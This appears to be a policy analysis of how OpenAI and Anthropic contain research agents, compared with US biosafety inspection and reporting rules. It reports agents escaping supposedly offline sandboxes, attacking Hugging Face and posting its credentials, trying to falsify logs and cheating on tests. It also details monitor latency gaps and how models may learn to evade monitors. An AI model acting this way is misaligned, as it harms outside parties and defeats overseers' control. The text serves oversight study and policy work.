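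The ban on indirect access addresses the main fault in July, when sandboxes that were supposed to be offline could reach an online service. The caching service needs the same scrutiny, because a web cache confines an agent only if no request can pass through it to the live web. In May, agents used an earlier web cache at OpenAI to write to Hugging Face as well as read from it.

### What counts as high-risk

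OpenAI has defined some of the work that requires its strictest safeguards. On August 18, it said that these safeguards applied to all work with Astra or its specialist cybersecurity models, and to any other cybersecurity work. Staff can usually tell whether work meets these criteria without estimating its risk.

The technical report, published eight days later, gives no such list for "high-risk or untrusted" workloads, and "untrusted" can be read in two ways. The August 18 post requires stronger isolation for "model-generated or otherwise untrusted code", which implies that all code written by a model is untrusted. Nearly every research agent would then need a strong sandbox, because nearly all write and run code. But the technical report refers to "high-risk or untrusted model code", which implies that OpenAI trusts some of it. An agent that tunes a training program would need a virtual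 machine under the first reading but might not under the second.

Anthropic's rules for outside testers have a simpler trigger, which doesn't require anyone to judge whether a test is dangerous. The rules apply in full when a tester uses its own software to run a cybersecurity evaluation on an unreleased model with reduced safeguards.

### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI's monitoring works in stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a small piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to slower AI investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and full sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags the activity. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert pages safety, security and research staff at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they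 can establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The rule changes what staff have to prove. On June 27, the people on call understood most of the problem but advised that the run could continue. Under the new rule, their diagnosis would have been a reason to pause if the system had rated the alert severe enough.

If OpenAI meets both targets, an agent could still run for an hour between detection and a pause. Parts of the July attack moved faster. On July 11, an agent uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC, and by 05:04 agents had posted working credentials for Hugging Face's production systems on their message board. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach, because the agents had already done many things that would have triggered it. An hour is probably fast enough when an attack has a long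 build-up, but it is too slow when the first suspicious act is also the harmful one.

The rule also relies on people to recognise false alarms. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use for longer. OpenAI requires conclusive evidence, which should reduce that error. In August, OpenAI was still building a system to end evaluations when nobody answers a page, and its long-term goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

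### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

All four of Anthropic's serious incidents happened in test environments that an outside company had built. In August, Anthropic therefore asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices that Anthropic also follows.

By default, each test must run in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The only outside connection is to the model, and the key for that connection stays outside the sandbox. Testers should check this configuration before every evaluation. If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic works with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its assigned scope.

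Before starting a series of runs, testers confirm that each task has a solution and let the model try to escape. During the runs, a monitor given the permitted scope tracks the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the agent leaves that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

Anthropic also now tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves the network open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false, as it did in all four incidents. None of the prompts in those incidents specified which systems the agent was allowed to attack.

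Better-worded instructions help some models more than others. When Anthropic reran parts of the Claude Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, but Claude Mythos 5 was much harder to deter. Instructions can therefore add to containment but not replace any of it.

### Pauses and restarts

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations in July and restarted them after adding several protections. A new classifier checks agents' actions for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This is faster than OpenAI's alert rule because no person has to decide before the action is blocked. Anthropic also moved its high-risk cybersecurity sandboxes to stronger isolation and searched the transcripts of recent internal evaluations.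 In tests run with its own sandbox software, it found no agent that had broken out to reach forbidden outside systems. It did find misconfigurations that agents had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

The company also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It told Axios it wanted time to install live monitoring and harden its sandboxes. Monitoring is harder during training because a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to evade the monitor. Anthropic modified the classifier to avoid this. By August 31, most of this training had resumed. Some environments were still waiting for human review, and others for an updated classifier.

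When OpenAI restarted its work, it quickly restored a limited way for agents to run code, then decided separately whether each workload could resume or needed changes first. It did not automatically clear even lower-risk cybersecurity evaluations.

A month after OpenAI published its plan, it had to pause again, stopping training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported on September 27 that an agent in a training run had got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot.

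### The end of live internet access

In October both companies adopted broader rules. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut live web access for its internal evaluations after the milder cases it disclosed that month. The cutoff applies to all of these evaluations and will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents, according to *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026).

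OpenAI made a similar change to training. On October 23, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company would no longer let its most advanced models use the internet while they train. The models now work with a stored version of the web (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). OpenAI concedes that it can't yet fully disconnect the underlying infrastructure, according to the Israeli news site ynet (2026). The agents' isolation therefore still depends on barriers between them and online systems.

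The October rules apply equally to spreadsheet tasks and cyberattack tasks. They restrict some harmless work, but nobody has to predict which tasks will lead an agent to try to go online. The rules would have helped in May, when the OpenAI agents that first tried to escape containment were doing ordinary tasks.

### Which measures are in place

The table gives the latest published state of each measure, mostly from late August. Some of the unfinished work may since have been completed.

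| Company | In place | Unfinished or planned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Virtual machines and two network layers required for high-risk or untrusted work | Much Astra work still paused in August until staff could move it |
| OpenAI | Stored web pages in place of the live internet when training its most advanced models | Complete disconnection of the infrastructure |
| OpenAI | Monitoring of training and evaluations that use tools, for models of Sol's ability or higher | Monitoring of every workload that uses tools |
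| OpenAI | Staff expected to pause work if they can't clear a severe alert in 30 minutes | Automatic shutdown; one tool to halt evaluations across the company |
| OpenAI | First attacks by its own testers on the new defences | Continuous attacks by AI agents |
| Anthropic | Practices for outside testers | Similar practices for partners that use Mythos 5 |
| Anthropic | Live blocking in its own cybersecurity evaluations and in higher-risk training that has resumed | Updated classifier for some paused training |
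| Anthropic | No live web access in internal evaluations | Conditions for restoring it |
| Anthropic | After-the-fact monitoring of most internal agent use | Controls that stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections |

OpenAI keeps work paused until it meets the company's most important requirements, so those requirements limit what it can do even where the engineering is unfinished. The unfinished shutdown tools are a more serious gap because they would matter during a breach.

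### How the rules compare with laboratory practice

Biological laboratories choose a biosafety level by considering the microbe and the procedure together. OpenAI applies its strictest safeguards if either the model or the task calls for them. A harmless experiment with Astra therefore gets the same security as a cyberattack exercise, as if a laboratory handled every sample of a dangerous virus at level 4, even samples it had already inactivated. This is burdensome, but it avoids the mistake the CDC made with its anthrax samples. Anthropic's rule for outside testers covers fewer experiments because it requires a combination of task, model and missing safeguards.

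Laboratory staff usually review their choice of containment level with a biosafety professional and a committee. OpenAI promises to clarify who can pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart, but its technical report does not identify who decides whether a workload is high-risk. A team that wants its experiment to run quickly has a reason to prefer a lower-risk classification.

Anthropic's verification practices for testers come close to the double check that CDC required after its anthrax accident. Testers attack the sandbox before a series of runs and check its settings before each evaluation, though the settings check helps only if the person doing it is independent of whoever set up the network. OpenAI relies more on repeated attacks by its own models, which can find faults that aren't on any checklist.

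The largest difference is who decides when work can restart. After the foot-and-mouth outbreak, Merial needed a new government licence. OpenAI and Anthropic set their own conditions and decided when they had met them. Anthropic set its strictest conditions after it froze its training environments in April, when it required a new certification for every repaired environment before returning it to a training run.

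### What the triggers leave out

Most of the triggers concern cybersecurity tasks, reduced safeguards, or whether a run counts as training or evaluation. That was a sensible starting point because all the severe incidents came from cybersecurity tests.

But an agent doing a company's ordinary research can fall outside all of these categories. The Claude agent that traced the crashing training jobs was working for an engineer, with access to the live cluster, and was not being tested or trained. Neither company's October restriction would clearly apply to such a run, although the agent could do more damage with that access than in many evaluations.

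Other protections cover part of this gap. Anthropic's clusters have blocked outbound traffic by default since a security effort that began in April, and the company has reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data. Automated review checks changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. For its most autonomous internal agents, Anthropic uses either a sandbox or the classifiers from Claude Code's automatic mode. Unlike a sandbox, a classifier has to recognise an action as dangerous to stop it, and the Claude Code classifiers would have missed one of Anthropic's three main incidents.

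OpenAI monitors all tool use by Astra, including during ordinary research. It was already monitoring its internal coding agents and long-running sessions before July. But monitoring alone doesn't limit what an agent can reach. An agent that works for 30 hours with an engineer's credentials may therefore be closely monitored but have only baseline containment, unless someone classifies its work as high-risk or OpenAI treats all model-written code as untrusted.

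A trigger based on access would close more of the gap. A company could require the stricter rules whenever an agent can change a live cluster, use credentials that work outside its sandbox, or write to a service that other agents read. It could also limit how long an agent runs unattended. These conditions are about as easy to check as whether a task involves cybersecurity. They would also cover much of the most useful research, so the stricter rules would have to allow an agent to repair a cluster without giving it enough access to take the cluster over.

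## Who sets the tier, inspects the containment and hears of a breach

OpenAI and Anthropic each decide which of their experiments need stricter containment, test the barriers themselves, and judge when it is safe to restart after a breach. In American biology, the laboratory, a committee that includes outsiders, and government inspectors share this work. Laboratories mostly choose their own biosafety levels, but those that hold the most dangerous pathogens have to admit inspectors and report every release.

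### How biologists classify their work

For most American experiments, the institution where the work takes place, rather than a federal official, chooses the biosafety level in consultation with the lead scientist, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). If the institution receives NIH money for work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, its institutional biosafety committee must assess that work. The current rules, as quoted by the University of Kansas Medical Center, require the committee to have at least five members, including at least two who represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution.

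NIH's August 2026 draft policy keeps the committee's two outside seats. The lead scientist would make a first risk assessment and select precautions. The committee would then make its own assessment, check the facilities and the staff's training, and set the containment level as a condition of approval. Members who work on the project or have a financial interest in it could answer questions but not take part in the decision. According to NIH, an approval would last three years at most, and any change that might affect safety would need a new review before the scientist made it.

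Insiders can easily outvote two outsiders, and the insiders' institution wants the grant money and the results. Publicity gives the outsiders some more influence. Since June 2025, NIH has required committees to post their meeting minutes online, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025).

According to an NIH comparison, current rules forbid delegated review, but the draft would let one committee member or a small group approve lower-risk classes of work, such as research with unmodified risk group 2 microbes. The full committee would not have to discuss these projects but would still receive a report of each approval.

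The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires scientists who apply for federal money to state in writing whether their project could count as dangerous gain-of-function research, which might make a pathogen more dangerous. If it could, a review group at their institution analyses the risks and benefits, and a single independent body for the whole government advises whether to fund it. That body should answer within 90 days where practicable.

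The main weakness is that a scientist can wrongly answer "no", so the independent body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of "no" answers each year. If it audited the full 25%, a single false answer would have a 25% chance of being audited, and the chance of auditing at least one of three false answers from an institution would be about 58% (1 − 0.75³). Baer (2026), in *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*, warns that an institution can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years if answers are deliberately false. She gives deadlines of October 18, 2026 for creating the independent body and January 16, 2027 for the institutional groups.

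### How AI companies classify theirs

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a panel of company staff. Under the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's safety framework, it reviews reports on a model's abilities and safeguards and advises company leaders on whether the safeguards are sufficient. The leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, approves decisions about developing and deploying models, interprets the safety policy and oversees how the company carries it out. The officer and the chief executive approve each risk report and make the final decision on whether its assessment is adequate. They normally make this decision before sending it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to choose some of its directors. But Anthropic requires both bodies to explicitly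 approve a decision to proceed if it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models make some of the risk unavoidable.

These bodies assess models and the company's overall risk. Their published duties don't include deciding whether a particular experiment needs a virtual machine or may use the internet, and none of them gives outsiders a vote on such questions. A committee with outside members could not meet about each of the thousands of runs a company starts, but it could delegate, as in NIH's delegated review. The committee could decide which kinds of project belong in each tier, let trained reviewers from other teams assign routine projects, and audit a random sample.

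### The Select Agent Program and its inspectors

A laboratory that holds select agents, the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, must normally register with the Federal Select Agent Program, whoever pays for its research. The program grew out of a law Congress passed in 1996, after someone illegally obtained plague bacteria by mail order. The original rules covered only transfers between laboratories. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress extended them to possession and use.

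According to GAO, the FBI checks the laboratory's staff, and inspectors visit before the Federal Select Agent Program issues or renews a registration, which lasts no more than three years. The laboratory must name an official responsible for compliance and keep written plans for security and biological safety. In 2024 the program had 230 registered institutions and carried out 196 inspections. It denied 18 people access to select agents but suspended or revoked no registrations, which could mean either that laboratories complied or that inspectors were lenient. In 2025 it issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days.

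CDC inspects laboratories that hold human pathogens and APHIS inspects those that hold animal and plant pathogens, but both agencies also run high-containment laboratories of their own. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) criticised the program because it was not structurally independent of some of the laboratories it oversaw. To reduce this conflict of interest, APHIS led inspections of CDC's laboratories under a 2012 agreement, and from March 2015 CDC was to lead inspections of laboratories owned by the Department of Agriculture, APHIS's parent department. But APHIS still led at least three inspections of the department's laboratories that year, including one of a laboratory that APHIS owned. Its officials told GAO that they had overlooked the change to the agreement.

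GAO also found that the program had never formally assessed which laboratory activities carried the most risk, so its inspections might not focus on them. The program had too few trained staff and no joint plan for hiring more. Program officials defended the arrangement, saying that inspectors could consult CDC and APHIS scientists about unfamiliar equipment and that CDC's emergency office could respond quickly to accidents such as the Army's shipments of live anthrax. They also said that most of the agencies' own laboratories were in different divisions from the inspectors.

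The two agencies agreed with all 11 of GAO's recommendations, and GAO has closed them all as implemented. In December 2017 the program adopted a procedure for checking, before and after each visit, that neither agency led an inspection of its own laboratories. An outside review of the program's independence followed in March 2019. By September 2020 inspectors were setting priorities with scores based on a laboratory's size, pathogens and past violations, and the program had developed joint training courses. These changes made the conflict of interest easier to manage, but it remains because the inspectors still work for agencies that own laboratories. In Great Britain, a separate health and safety agency oversees laboratories that work with pathogens. Even independent inspectors could miss as much as the program did during the years when Dugway was shipping live anthrax.

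### Laboratories outside the rules

No general US law on laboratory safety covers pathogens that are not select agents. The Congressional Research Service notes that other federal rules are mostly conditions of funding, so they generally don't cover privately funded research. NIH's draft policy would cover some of this research, because an institution that takes any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all its research in scope. The July 2026 policy requires institutions with federal life sciences funding to report dangerous privately funded projects each year. The U.S. Government only encourages institutions without such funding to take equivalent precautions, and it acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require further legislation.

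AI companies fund most of their own research, so a system like NIH's would have little power over them. Registration by law, as for select agents, would be a better model because it applies regardless of who funds the research.

### Who inspects an AI company

No US agency has a general right to enter an AI company and test the containment of its research agents. Outside review depends mainly on agreements with the companies. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of some heavily redacted risk reports, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request other reviews. Anthropic selects the reviewer with the trust's approval. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in the company.

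Reviewers receive the report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days and lets reviewers publish their disagreements, including complaints about how it treated them. They can't reveal confidential information, but they can say whether its removal was justified and whether it affects their criticisms. These are fairly strong terms for reviewing a document, but they don't entitle reviewers to enter the company's systems and check whether a sandbox is offline. About once a year, another outside review checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

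METR has had closer access, but OpenAI kept its safeguards out of the Hugging Face investigation, and Anthropic removed key evidence from the published study of its research speed. GAO judges oversight bodies by their independence, ability to carry out reviews, expertise, openness and power to enforce rules. METR is separate from the companies it studies and has expertise, but it can't enter a company without permission or order a run to stop.

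Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of the most capable general-purpose models, obtain access to their models to evaluate them, and impose fines. These powers cover models on the European market, so it is unclear how far they extend to a model that a company uses only for its own research.

### What the law requires companies to report

The Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 3* requires laboratories to report the theft, loss or release of a select agent as soon as they discover it. Guidance from APHIS/CDC allows seven days for the written form and applies the reporting duty to diagnostic laboratories that find a select agent in a patient's sample. A worker's exposure counts as a release, which helps explain why laboratories filed 273 release reports in 2024. None of the reported releases involved illness.

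GovAI notes that the companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, but the law sets no minimum strength for containment.

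New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It largely follows California's law but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office to oversee developers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to assess risks throughout a model's development and to protect against insider threats, including a model that copies its own weights out or sabotages work.

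| Rule | What a company or laboratory must report | Deadline after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| US select agent rules | Any theft, loss or release | Immediately; written form within 7 days |
| NIH draft policy | Possible laboratory infections, releases that could endanger the community, any incident at level 3 or 4 | 24 hours; full report within 30 days |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
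| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

The law's definitions of an incident matter more than its reporting deadlines. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the intrusion at Hugging Face injured nobody. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents that tried to falsify their logs might qualify, but OpenAI could argue that such small trials didn't raise the risk enough. OpenAI may therefore not have had to report its most serious breach to California.

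The EU code mentions cyberattacks more directly. But most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so it is debatable whether the code applied to them.

Reporting deadlines also have no effect until someone discovers the breach. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, so a legal deadline of one day after discovery would have made little difference compared with fifteen. A reporting rule for research agents would also need to require regular searches of transcripts and network records. News of a breach must also reach the people who will handle the next one, which did not happen with OpenAI's first message board. Anthropic lets staff report violations of its policy anonymously and promises them protection from retaliation. At least one board member must be able to receive complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer.

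### Near misses and public reports

NIH's draft would require laboratories at levels 3 and 4 to report equipment failures that could have led to a release, even when the backup worked. A similar rule for AI would cover an agent that broke out of an inner sandbox and was stopped by an outer one. Other developers using the same inner sandbox would then learn that it had failed.

People may hide near misses if a report could cost them money. The draft therefore creates a separate national centre to which institutions could send confidential reports. NIH promises not to use these reports for enforcement or funding decisions unless the incident caused an infection or a release into the environment. For research that combines AI with biology, GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes a central register of incidents and near misses that would build on the Select Agent Program's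 reports.

Under the draft, institutions would have to post final reports of more serious incidents on their websites, with permitted redactions, for at least five years. Federal agencies have been less open about their own decisions. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that the health department told other federal bodies, but not the public, how many projects involved certain higher-risk pathogens and what precautions those projects took. The department neither accepted nor rejected GAO's recommendation to publish more.

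### The proposals of late 2026

Three major proposals to regulate advanced AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article that month in Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared them. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

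- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast abilities grow.

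Approval before release would come too late for breaches like those of 2026, which happened during training and testing. Evaluators inside a company could examine experiments at that stage if the final law let them see internal systems and transcripts. Liability would also give developers a reason to consider harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face when deciding how much to spend on containment. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and research agents would probably be far more capable by then.

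Dario Amodei's November essay proposes some of the same measures. He wants the law to require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause but would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would directly affect research agents, and evaluators could use the time to test a model's containment before the company gave the model wide access.

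### Objections to outside inspection

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Capture means that an industry bends its regulations to serve itself, for instance by supporting requirements that only the largest companies can afford. Lawmakers could limit that danger by applying the rules only to the most capable models, and Anthropic says that regulators should spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Evaluators who spend years inside one company may also come to see its problems as its managers do, which narrower rules wouldn't prevent. Rotating evaluators between companies, paying them from public funds and having a second team repeat some of their checks would help.

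Inspection need not cost much. CDC and APHIS spent about $26.5 million on the Select Agent Program in 2016, or roughly $96,000 for each of the 276 laboratories then registered. The same budget could pay for much closer inspection of a handful of AI companies. Delay would be a bigger problem, because a 90-day review is tolerable for a biology grant that lasts several years but not for an experiment that an agent can finish in an afternoon. Regulators would have to approve classes of experiment in advance and inspect samples of the work afterwards.

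Companies also worry that inspectors will leak trade secrets, some of which could be dangerous if misused. Biologists face the same problem. GAO found no agreement on how much more the Select Agent Program could safely publish, and the July 2026 policy suggests confidentiality agreements for reviewers. But a report on containment could reveal much less than a report on research methods. An inspector could publish that an agent had reached the internet from a supposedly offline sandbox without saying what the agent was working on, and could withhold details of the flaw until the company fixed it.

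The shortage of skilled inspectors is harder to solve. Many of the people who best understand agents and sandboxes work for the companies, just as the Select Agent Program relied on scientists from agencies that it also inspected. Government experts make mistakes too, and AISI's specialists left agents with open internet access for three days. Regulators could start with checks that require less judgement, such as trying to reach an outside address from a sandbox. This is much easier than deciding whether a model has dangerous goals, and it could have exposed the open connections behind all four of Anthropic's serious incidents. It would probably not have exposed the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service, because finding those would have taken inspectors skilled enough to attack the service themselves.

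## Fixed levels, case-by-case arguments or strong containment for everything

An inspector can check an experiment only against a requirement that somebody has already written. The argument for writing those requirements as tiers has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Research agents differ widely in the harm they could do.
2. Containment costs research time.
3. People can judge the differences before an agent starts work.
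4. A few published levels guide people better than a fresh judgment each time.
5. Containment requirements should therefore rise in levels.

The differences in harm and the time containment takes show only that containment should be proportionate, which many people already accept. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that a system that summarises papers should not face the same rules as one that can order materials and control chemical experiments. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends matching containment to risk in biological research that uses AI. Someone could agree with both and still want to judge every project separately. The case for fixed levels also depends on whether people can judge the differences in advance, and whether they judge them better with published levels than without.

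### Do agents differ in the harm they could do?

Sorting agents by risk achieves little if they share a computing cluster where any agent can end up with the same access as the most dangerous one. OpenAI's agents, for example, had tasks ranging from spreadsheets to cyberattacks but shared their discoveries through one package service.

The fault there was in the cluster. Once projects have separate services and credentials, an agent that tunes code can't use a route that an attacking agent has found. But the objection does show that, in any tier system, two projects can be in different tiers only if neither agent can read what the other writes. Otherwise both need the stricter tier.

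### Does containment cost research time?

In July, OpenAI announced in *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* that it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after its own incident. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), several AISI teams then worked on tighter internet controls, live monitoring and better test design, and AISI was ready to resume most evaluations only around October 1.

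Much of that burden is temporary, because an organisation has to rebuild its test environments only once. Strong containment can even save time, because nobody needs to approve each action an agent takes inside a tight boundary. For example, Anthropic publishes a container setup that lets Claude Code run unattended.

The lasting drawback of containment is that it keeps an agent from doing some work, such as repairing a live cluster. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, calls full disconnection "remarkably expensive" given how companies run large models. Containment therefore has serious drawbacks for some research and minor ones for the rest, so even the lightest tier should include every measure whose drawbacks are minor.

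### Can people judge the differences in advance?

Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in its announcement *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.

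Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, explains in a longer essay of the same name that Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Risk can also change during a run. Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, said OpenAI had mistakenly relied on one assessment at the start of its test (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). Alabi thinks that whenever a long-running agent gains an ability, its developer should reconsider which tools the agent can use and whether the task should continue.

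These objections are most damaging to levels based on what a model can do. Levels based on an agent's access and permitted running time are less vulnerable, because reviewers can establish both on the first day without a laboratory trial and treat any later change as a new project. Alabi's objection still holds when an agent gains access that nobody gave it, because only monitoring can then show that the project no longer fits its tier.

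*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* suggests that developers should give a system more autonomy only after it has proved reliable with less. The evidence has to come from similar work, because success at analysing papers doesn't show that a system can safely run a chemistry laboratory.

### Do published levels help?

Karnofsky's essay contains some of the best evidence for both sides. ASL-3 required Claude to resist users who tried to trick it into helping with chemical or biological weapons. Researchers had to build filters, engineers had to run them cheaply in products, and other staff had to decide which customers to exempt. These people had different managers and priorities. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached the same standard without something very like its policy, largely because everyone knew the company had publicly declared the goal.

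Meeting the requirements for the levels above ASL-3 could have meant pausing development for years, so a finding that a model had reached one of those levels could have badly damaged Anthropic. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions. He also warns that staff who consider a rule unreasonable may follow its wording and ignore its purpose.

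That pressure depends on how much crossing the line disrupts a project. A research team has little reason to fight a tier that adds a virtual machine and two days of preparation, but a strong reason to fight one that stops its project for a year. Karnofsky concludes that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

Fixed levels also have to be clear. Some Anthropic staff thought ASL-3 security meant that even sophisticated employees with authorised access could not steal the model weights, while others thought it meant much less.

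Another objection is that risk doesn't come in steps. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says that when Anthropic revised its policy in March 2025, it observed that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The dangers of microbes don't either, but a laboratory still has to choose which kind of room to build. AI developers similarly maintain a few kinds of sandbox, so tiers could match the environments a developer can build and test, with extra measures for projects that fall between tiers.

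### Fixed levels

An outsider can easily check a fixed requirement, and a manager who wants an exception has to ask for one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that, to outsiders, the central point of Anthropic's levels was to force the company to do what it had promised, even at great expense, or admit that it hadn't.

But a company that writes its own levels can loosen them. A critic in the forum discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* noted that even the first version let Anthropic decide afterwards that a test had been too conservative. The critic thought the 2024 version was worse, because its safeguards depended on leaders' personal judgment instead of the results of tests chosen beforehand.

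A level can also keep its name while covering less. Another critique, in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, points out that the 2024 version replaced the first policy's "containment" with "security" and no longer addressed a model copying itself out of the company. That was a serious omission for research agents.

Specific measures also go out of date, as happened in 2026 with the standard virtual machines that Schneier warned about. A better rule would state what kind of attack a barrier must withstand, list the measures that currently pass, and set a date for retesting them.

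### Case-by-case safety arguments

A safety argument can cover details that no list anticipated, which is why Anthropic prefers arguments to lists it considers "overly rigid" for future models. Karnofsky thinks arguments also encourage honesty, because staff can report a high risk more freely when the report doesn't automatically trigger a pause. Mowshowitz agrees, though he is otherwise a severe critic of the new policy.

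Mowshowitz mainly objects that a company can always write an argument that convinces itself if the decision matters enough. Even readers who trust Anthropic to judge its own arguments may not trust OpenAI, Google or Meta to do the same. GovAI became more favorable to the policy after studying it, but still warns that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

Anthropic partly agrees. Version 3.0 of its policy says that outside bodies should ideally decide which developers must make safety arguments and which arguments are good enough. Mowshowitz acknowledges that this solution is dangerous too, since a government with this power could veto releases arbitrarily. He wants more concrete requirements until there is a process that people can trust.

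Publishing an argument restrains its author somewhat. After Anthropic published its report on the ASL-3 safeguards, staff discussing a change often pointed out that the company would have to explain it in the next update. This restraint is weaker than a fixed rule, but it applies to changes that no rule covers.

Good arguments also take time to write. If a company starts 200 research projects a week and each argument takes two working days to write and review, it would need 80 people working full time on arguments. Case-by-case arguments make more sense for a small number of unusual or very dangerous projects, much as WHO kept case-by-case review for maximum containment when it gave up fixed levels.

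### Strong containment for every agent

Giving every agent strong containment removes the risk of putting a dangerous one in the wrong tier. OpenAI and Anthropic took a step toward this in October, when they cut live internet access for whole categories of work, regardless of the individual task.

How much time strict containment for every project would waste per breach prevented depends on how often reviewers make mistakes. Suppose that 500 of a company's 10,000 projects are dangerous, and that reviewers wrongly give 50 of those light containment. Strict containment for every project would cover those 50 but also restrict the 9,500 harmless ones. If it delayed each harmless project by one working day, the company would lose 190 working days for every misclassified project it covered. If only one in 100 misclassified projects would have led to a breach, the company would lose 19,000 working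 days for each breach it prevented.

A measure that took six minutes per project, such as disconnecting a network the agent doesn't need, would require only about 240 working days per breach prevented. These numbers are invented, but they give some reason to think that a company should apply quick measures to every agent and reserve time-consuming ones for higher tiers.

People may also work around strict rules. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupted the agent more often. An engineer who can't finish a project in a sealed sandbox might move it to a less protected machine, where containment would be weaker than under a well-chosen lower tier. According to Karnofsky, burdensome rules with modest benefits can also turn staff against safety work in general.

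### Does containment only buy time?

Some critics think the choice between these systems matters less than how companies train their models. After the attack on Hugging Face, Mowshowitz wrote that "a stronger box is not the answer", because more capable models will eventually escape it. He cites AISI's finding that Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat on 7.8% of its tests and GPT-5.6 Sol on 12.6%. He wants companies to fix the training that produces such behavior, but admits that nobody knows how.

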